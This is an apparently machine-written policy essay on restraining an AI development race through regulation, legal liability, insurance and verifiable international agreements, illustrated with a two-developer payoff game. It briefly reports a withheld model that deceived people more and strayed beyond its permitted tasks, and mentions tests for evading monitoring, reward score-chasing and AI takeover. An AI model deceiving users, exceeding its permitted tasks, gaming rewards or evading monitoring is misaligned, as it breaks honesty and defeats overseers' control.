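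The two crashes of the 737 MAX, the aircraft Boeing had hurried, also show that a regulator can come to depend on the company it is checking. The FAA had decades of experience with a well-understood technology, yet it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. The crashes happened in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, so the 95% figure includes neither.

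### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. Each law's coverage depends partly on the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | All developers of such models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model and summarise its training data; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |
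| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Providers and users of AI for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing | Manage risks, check data quality and provide for human oversight | The same | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
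| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply first to uses such as hiring, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

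Two smaller proposals from the June 2023 paper have counterparts in the EU Act. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to justify and report where their training data comes from, how they collected it and what they use it for. They argue that the use of personal data and hateful content adds to the frenzied pace of development. The Act requires only a public summary of training data. Hendrycks and colleagues also want people to confirm important decisions, above all the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because AI systems' results are often reasonable but not highly reliable. The Act includes human oversight duties, but the EU has postponed them, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

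The American laws require less than seems necessary if the race argument is right. Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and faces a penalty if it breaks its own rules. A careful developer may therefore bind itself more tightly than a careless one, so the law doesn't really set a common standard. It mostly punishes companies for misleading the public about their precautions, not for taking too few. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

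The penalties also look small compared with what a developer could gain by winning. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that could owe it under SB 53. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Bad publicity might worry such a company more than the fine. The European penalty is more serious because it grows with the company. At 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which comes closer to removing the reward for speed.

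There is little enforcement to judge so far, since California's law is less than a year old and the European Commission's power to fine general-purpose AI developers is a few months old. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which has much older powers to police unfair and deceptive business practices, disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the investigation follows a series of incidents with AI agents and concerns what the companies disclosed and how they contained their systems.

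Parts of the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one. A strict federal law would suit the race argument well, since it would bind every American developer equally, but a weak one would replace the states' standards with lower ones. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to set a minimum and opposes a broad override of the states.

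### Thresholds that miss their target

Legislators use computing power as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, though that link has weakened. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal for limiting the pace of AI development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese news report on his post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

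California counts both initial training and later stages, such as fine-tuning, toward its threshold. Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The two numbers are therefore comparable, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded it, and a reply to backslashN suggests that its largest models may well do so. But the requirements to publish reports on new models and to report serious incidents apply only to models above the threshold.

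The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, which California's law does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Some capable models might still fall below the European threshold, depending on what "far fewer" means.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he added that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

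Lowering the computation threshold helps only for a time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A threshold ten times lower would therefore keep covering models of that ability for roughly two years. California's Department of Technology must consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether to recommend new definitions, but the legislature would still have to act on any recommendation.

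Limits could also be based on measurements of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. The figures for four OpenAI models, which IT之家 reports from his post, support his objection. The capability scores in these figures come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

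| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. It might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, which carries the same risk of score-chasing as in the boat-racing game. In practice, scores are also hard to compare because companies use different data and divide text into different units, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

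Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company. Tests of a finished model are closer to what legislators care about, but they happen later, when the developer has already spent the money and wants to release its product.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose regulating companies' use of computing power as a whole. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and much of the difference goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think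 the delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. A company could not escape the cap by training many small models, but it could try to pass off capability research as safety research, since the two often overlap.

### Slow law and fast progress

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The first of the postponed high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal. Developers seem to be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate in *AI R&D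 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If capabilities advanced twice as fast across the industry, developers would make as much progress during Europe's sixteen-month postponement as in 32 months at the earlier rate.

Legislatures can act faster than that. California's SB 53 was introduced and signed within nine months in 2025, though it was easier to pass because it asked for relatively little. A law can also set out a procedure and leave the details to an agency that can revise them. Amodei's proposals for federal law partly take this approach. UA.News reports that he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

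According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. This would give regulators time, and because the rule would apply to all of them, no company would lose its place to an American rival. Foreign rivals could still catch up, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could probably slow down alone and keep its lead.

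### Voluntary restraint

Companies sometimes hold back models before any law requires it. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI's standards had enough force to stop a planned release, but the delay was short, since the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users may also be a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to withhold it too.

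Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it was delaying the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that the company wanted better safeguards first and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

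Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either commitment, because only the company knows the original schedule and decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog accepts that some delay occurred. Anthropic had mentioned one in an October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products and that its shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. Investors do not seem to have seen the six-week delay as a major setback, although some funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

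Amodei argues that responsible companies can start a "race to the top". Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. This could slightly change developers' incentives, since care would attract talent. In his post on Amodei's essay, thezvi replies that Anthropic also races to build more capable AI, which pushes its competitors to do the same. Even Amodei thinks that voluntary measures are insufficient and that only law can make compliance widespread.

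On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other".

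Mutual policing could help if companies held back only when they trusted their rivals to do the same. The accord gives them little basis for that trust because, as AI Central points out, it contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. In the two-developer game, a promise with no penalty changes no payoffs, so each developer still does better by being fast.

### Who writes the rules?

AI Central suspects that the accord is also meant to shut out smaller competitors. In it, the companies accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If they became law, the signatories would have written the rules and would already comply with them, since the accord's four layers resemble what the largest developers already do. Smaller companies would have to set up the same measures from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has likewise described the leading companies'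 safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Fixed compliance costs make this easy. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20%. Legislators can limit this by exempting small companies, as California largely does. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as training becomes more efficient.

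Large companies' support for regulation does not show that it would be bad. In the two-developer game, both developers would welcome a binding rule because it would raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3. How much a particular rule would burden the company that supports it is more informative. McCandlish expects the lower threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal an odd way to hold back competitors, although a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford to comply.

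Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. AI Central observes that in the weeks before the accord, the signatories had publicly called for stronger measures than any it contains. One was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei has since proposed requiring this by law and giving the evaluators the same access as employees. Such evaluators could give regulators knowledge they lack. But unless someone other than the company appointed and paid them, the evaluators could become as dependent on it as the FAA was on Boeing.

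## Would legal liability make developers pay for the risks they take?

Safety rules set precautions in advance, whereas legal liability lets developers choose their own but makes them pay if their systems hurt someone. A developer usually knows its own system better than a regulator does, so if it expects to pay for the damage, it has a reason to look for precautions that the rules leave out.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI because developers may be best placed to reduce the risks. People can adapt a model to harmful tasks, and the model may also fail to do what its users intend. They give the example of strict liability, under which a company would pay for the harm however careful it had been. They expect companies to respond by reducing risks and buying insurance, which would bring the price of AI services closer to their full cost,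 including the cost to bystanders.

Legal liability has been proposed as a remedy for malicious use, but it also changes the payoffs in a race. In the two-developer game, a developer facing a careful rival gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Suppose racing also adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people 1,000, an expected cost of 10. If the developer had to pay all of it, its payoff from racing would fall to −5 against a careful rival and −9 against a fast one. Being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

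### Strict liability and negligence

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who has developed the idea furthest, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that American law is not set up to deal with catastrophic AI risk. One reason is that victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Weil writes in his summary of the paper, titled *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that this would be extremely difficult. The victim would have to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and deciding not to build the system does not legally count as one.

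How much the choice between strict liability and negligence matters depends on how often courts recognise carelessness. Suppose an accident causes 1,000 in damage, and its chance is 0.2% with careful development and 1.2% with racing. Under strict liability, a careful developer expects to pay 2 and a racing one 12. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, and a racing one still expects to pay 12 if courts always recognise carelessness, so negligence would deter racing slightly more. But if victims could prove carelessness only one time in ten, the racing developer would expect to pay 1.2, less than the 2 it gains by racing.

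Strict liability also gives a careful developer a reason to worry about the remaining 0.2%. The developer might build fewer risky systems, or invent safeguards that no court would have required. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't insist on strict liability. They want companies to be held responsible, under any regime, for harm that more careful development, testing or standards could have prevented, which is close to a negligence test.

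American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, its owner has to pay, even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil thinks courts could treat the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems in the same way. But the doctrine covers only uncommon activities. Few companies train the most capable models, while many people and businesses use them, so the argument is easier to make for training than for use.

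### When a company cannot pay

These calculations all assume that the developer can pay for the damage. If it is worth only 50, it can lose at most 50 in a disaster that costs 1,000. Its expected cost from racing then falls from 10 to 0.5, so it gets 4.5 by racing against a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay what a court orders.

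With a 1% chance of disaster, liability deters only developers worth more than 200. If one developer is worth 300 and the other 50, the richer one holds back and gets 0, while the poorer one races and gets 4.5. Liability on its own could therefore let the company with fewer assets win the market. A rich company could also avoid the deterrent by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

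The largest AI companies can pay for a lot of harm, but a pandemic that began with AI-assisted bioterrorism could cost trillions of dollars. Smaller companies may fail over much smaller sums. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Dupré (2026) reported in October on the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, which had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and had serious revenue problems. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company usually has to share what is left with its other creditors.

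### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require companies to carry enough insurance before they train or deploy advanced AI. Weil would increase the required coverage with a system's dangerous capabilities. If an insurer covered the whole 1,000 in the example, it would have to charge a racing developer about 10 more than a careful one. A policy for 250 could be enough to change the developer's choice, because it would cost a racing developer an extra 2.5, which is still more than it gains by racing. However, most of the victims' losses would then go uncompensated.

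This works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. If both paid the same premium, racing would still bring an extra 2, and an insured company might become less careful because the insurer would pay for the harm. But an insurer that can judge the risk has an advantage over the company's own managers, who may be too optimistic. In Weil's scheme, the managers would have to persuade an insurer to sell them a policy they could afford before they could go ahead.

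Nobody yet sells enough insurance to cover the biggest AI developers' potential liabilities. Insurers who specialise in AI put these in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to limits of $50 million, which would pay at most 0.5% of a $10 billion claim. Small policies may still help, because insurers often run simulated tests of a system before covering it, which amounts to an outside audit.

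Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Ordinary insurance policies are covering less AI harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. But in January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy wording for much of the American market introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that counted 2,369 such exclusions in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026. Some new policies that do cover AI exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule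 out the most capable models.

Cyber insurers have done the opposite, and leading ones now state that they cover security failures caused by AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also cites an executive at the broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Insurers normally rely on their customers' accidents being mostly independent, but a flaw in one widely used model can harm thousands of businesses at once.

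### Damages for near misses

Some disasters would bankrupt the insurers too, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil therefore proposes collecting the money beforehand. When an AI system does a smaller harm whose causes could also produce a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Their size would reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

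In the running example, suppose that racing also brings a 10% chance of a small accident that costs 5. A disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost 1,000, of which the company can pay only 50, so the expected shortfall is 1% of 950, or 9.5. To recover 9.5 on average, a court would have to add 95 to the damages for each small accident. The company could not pay that in full, but a 10% chance of losing all 50 would cost it 5 on average, so racing would no longer be profitable.

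If small accidents happened only 1% of the time, they would cost the company 0.5 on average and the disaster another 0.5, so it would still race. Weil acknowledges in a reply to a reader that the scheme would not work very well where companies expect few warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without removing the danger behind them. Weil wants damages to depend heavily on how far precautions against the small harm would also prevent the large one, but a court would find that hard to estimate. A company would also have a strong reason to conceal a near miss if admitting it could cost the company everything it owned.

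Current law is also an obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent lets them award such damages for a disaster that never happened. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea. A statute would also give developers advance notice, whereas courts have to wait for a case and may take years to decide it.

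### The nuclear precedent

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American nuclear industry shares the cost of large accidents. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. The law protects the industry from claims above that limit and leaves Congress to decide what to do about them.

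*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for the most serious AI accidents. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap well above what they could pay from their own assets, and nobody else would be liable. Developers would have to carry insurance. Suppliers and customers would not need separate cover for the same accident, so insurers could commit more money to the developer's policy.

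A shared fund is better at compensating victims than at stopping a race. Suppose ten developers each promise up to 50, creating a fund of 500. If one of them races and adds a 1% chance of using up the fund, the expected cost is 5, but the racing developer pays only 0.5. The other nine pay the remaining 4.5, so they have reason to inspect the tenth and demand higher contributions from it. They might need legal permission to do this, but Senator Josh Hawley, a prominent supporter of liability, firmly opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together.

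### Who caused the harm?

To collect damages, a victim has to connect the harm to a particular company. Weil expects this to be easier for AI than for climate change, because people can often trace an AI harm to one system and its developer. It may be harder after a terrorist attack if the attacker got information from several chatbots and a library. The research organisation LawAI recommends joint and several liability, which would let a victim collect the full amount from any company that shared responsibility and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

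Some users alter a model before using it to do harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat anyone who substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. That seems fair when the modifier is a large company, but if the modifier is an anonymous person with no money, the victim gets nothing unless the original developer is also liable.

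The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can train away the safeguards, and the developer can neither see this happen nor recall the copies. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposes making developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes that follow the release of a model's weights, even if the release was accidental. Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would rely on outside evaluations, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra to cover. If the premium for a dangerous model were very high, its developer would probably keep the weights private, which is one of the proposal's aims.

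Contracts can also shift the cost of an AI's mistakes from the provider to its customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not normally stop an injured outsider from suing the provider. But if the customer ends up paying, the provider has less reason to make the model safer, even though it has the most control over it. LawAI suggests that Congress consider limiting these arrangements.

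### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU has passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defect even if it was not negligent. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either when technical complexity makes proof too hard. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable for it. The directive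 exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help developers who don't fully understand their own models.

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed a strict product liability claim to go ahead in May 2025. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court rejected the company's blanket argument about software. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left the question open. The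 parties settled before the court decided whether the design was defective.

OpenAI now faces larger groups of cases. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. In October, eight state attorneys general each sued the company in their own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people.

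Two disputes concern harm to people other than the user, the kind of harm that matters most for externalities. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate continue alongside a state case on behalf of his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

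The other dispute, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, comes close to the malicious use that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI argues chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts agree, developers will have less reason to guard against misuse.

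A negligence claim can succeed even where a product liability claim does not. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. The judge upheld the verdict in June, but Meta expects to overturn it on appeal.

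Members of Congress have proposed very different answers, and none of these bills had become law by early December 2026:

- **The AI LEAD Act** would treat AI systems as products. Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares them to a defective toy car whose maker parents can sue.
- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, deals with hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.
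- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- **Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill** would protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their systems. PYMNTS notes that developers would have to publish key design details to qualify.

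Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing further legislation on company liability, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

### Would liability stop useful work?

Full strict liability can discourage developers from selling AI systems that benefit society, because they pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical AI system brings the public benefits worth 10, of which the developer receives 3 in sales, and causes expected harm of 5. Society is better off with the system, but under full strict liability the developer would lose 2 by selling it. This is one reason the nuclear-style proposal tries to keep premiums affordable. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries about businesses that use AI as well as those that develop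 it, and wants insurance to speed up adoption.

The AI LEAD Act's supporters answer that companies could continue to innovate, and say in their summary for the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would simply reward safer design. This argument is persuasive for a product whose makers can fix its faults cheaply, but it does not help the medical system in the example if no better design exists. A government could subsidise such a system for its public benefits and still make the developer pay for harm. Without either measure, the people the system injures in effect bear the losses while everyone else benefits.

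Compulsory insurance would be harder for small companies to afford than for large ones, which can also cover more of their losses themselves. Yet liability without insurance favors small companies, because a company with few assets has less to lose by racing. A premium based on a model's dangerous capabilities would be fairer than a flat one, since a small company with a harmless product would pay little. It would still keep out a small company with a dangerous model and no money to cover the harm.

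Scholars also disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, the harm that developers impose on others. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Their view is stronger for the largest disasters because of the judgment-proof problem, unless legislators adopt something like the punitive damages Weil proposes. For smaller harms, victims can sue under existing law without waiting for a regulator.

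Opponents of new restrictions in the United States also worry about falling behind China. Courts can reach a foreign company that has customers or property in the country, but they have little power over one that has neither. They have even less power over a foreign government's military programme, so a state that fears defeat could keep racing however much its rival's companies had to pay in damages.

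## Can rival states agree to restrain AI, and check that the others comply?

A country that regulates its own developers may lose the race. Suppose developers in two states play the earlier two-developer game, and only the first state punishes racing, with an expected penalty of 3. Against a careful rival, its developers would get 2 for racing and 3 for being careful. Against a racing rival, they would get −2 for racing and 0 for being careful, so they are careful in both cases. The second state has no penalty, so its developers race and get 5, while the first state's developers get 0.

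A government that foresees this has a reason not to regulate at all. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed international coordination, ideally with verification and enforcement, which would remove that reason by holding developers in every participating country to common standards. Leaders can make or abandon an informal agreement in an afternoon, while a treaty may take years to negotiate and ratify.

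Enforcing either is difficult because no court or police force can compel the United States or China to obey. An expected penalty above 2 for racing would again make both sides careful. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) found few concrete proposals for imposing such penalties on major powers, and could suggest little beyond severe economic sanctions. A state that thinks its survival is at stake may race despite sanctions, and its rival's most credible threat is to stop complying too.

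### How quickly must states catch a cheat?

That threat works only if the two states expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose they play the game repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Each state is careful until it discovers that the other has raced, and races from then on.

A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 in each of the k rounds before its rival finds out, and 1 in every round after that, for a total of (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 0.5.

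| Rounds before discovery (k) | Smallest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Slow inspection therefore works only between patient governments. Leaders who care mainly about the next election, or who doubt that the agreement will last, have a low d and will comply only if they expect cheating to be discovered quickly.

However, inspectors do not have to catch every violation. If they have a probability p of detecting cheating in each round, restraint holds when d(1 + p) is at least 1. The required probability per round is about 11% when d is 0.9 and 67% when d is 0.6.

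This reasoning holds only if the rival can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. If a few months of secret work gave one state the power to dominate the other, the other would have no later round in which to retaliate. Faster progress in AI also makes a given delay in detection more dangerous, because a hidden project advances further in the same time.

### What could inspectors check?

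Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings and electricity. Inspectors could look for all of these.

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 60 of its registered chips, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

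Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a registry could cover much of the supply by starting with a few factories. But it would miss any chips that factories did not report. China is building its own chip industry, and as that industry grew, a registry without Chinese factories would cover less of China's computing power.

Inspectors who locate the chips would still need to find out what their owner does with them. Data centres could keep records of their training runs, perhaps using tamper-resistant hardware on the chips. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of a declared run and check that they got the same result. They would also need to account for the rest of the chips' working time, since an owner could declare one run and hide another.

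Electricity use is hard to conceal. A hundred thousand advanced chips and their cooling draw more than 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment, and grid operators can measure the load. This helps inspectors find large sites, but power use alone may not show whether a site is training a new model, because a data centre that serves millions of customers may use just as much.

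Whistleblowers could reveal what a building is for. A big project needs many engineers, and an agreement could give them legal protection and an international body to report to. The protection would be much weaker in a country that imprisons people for revealing state secrets, so one side's violations would be more likely to be reported than the other's.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that several imperfect methods together could detect a project to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks). They expect such a project to need huge data centres that satellites could easily see.

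They are much less hopeful about an agreement on AI in general. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may help its enemies. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements are easiest when a military technology looks different from its civilian counterpart and is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces, and general-purpose AI meets neither condition.

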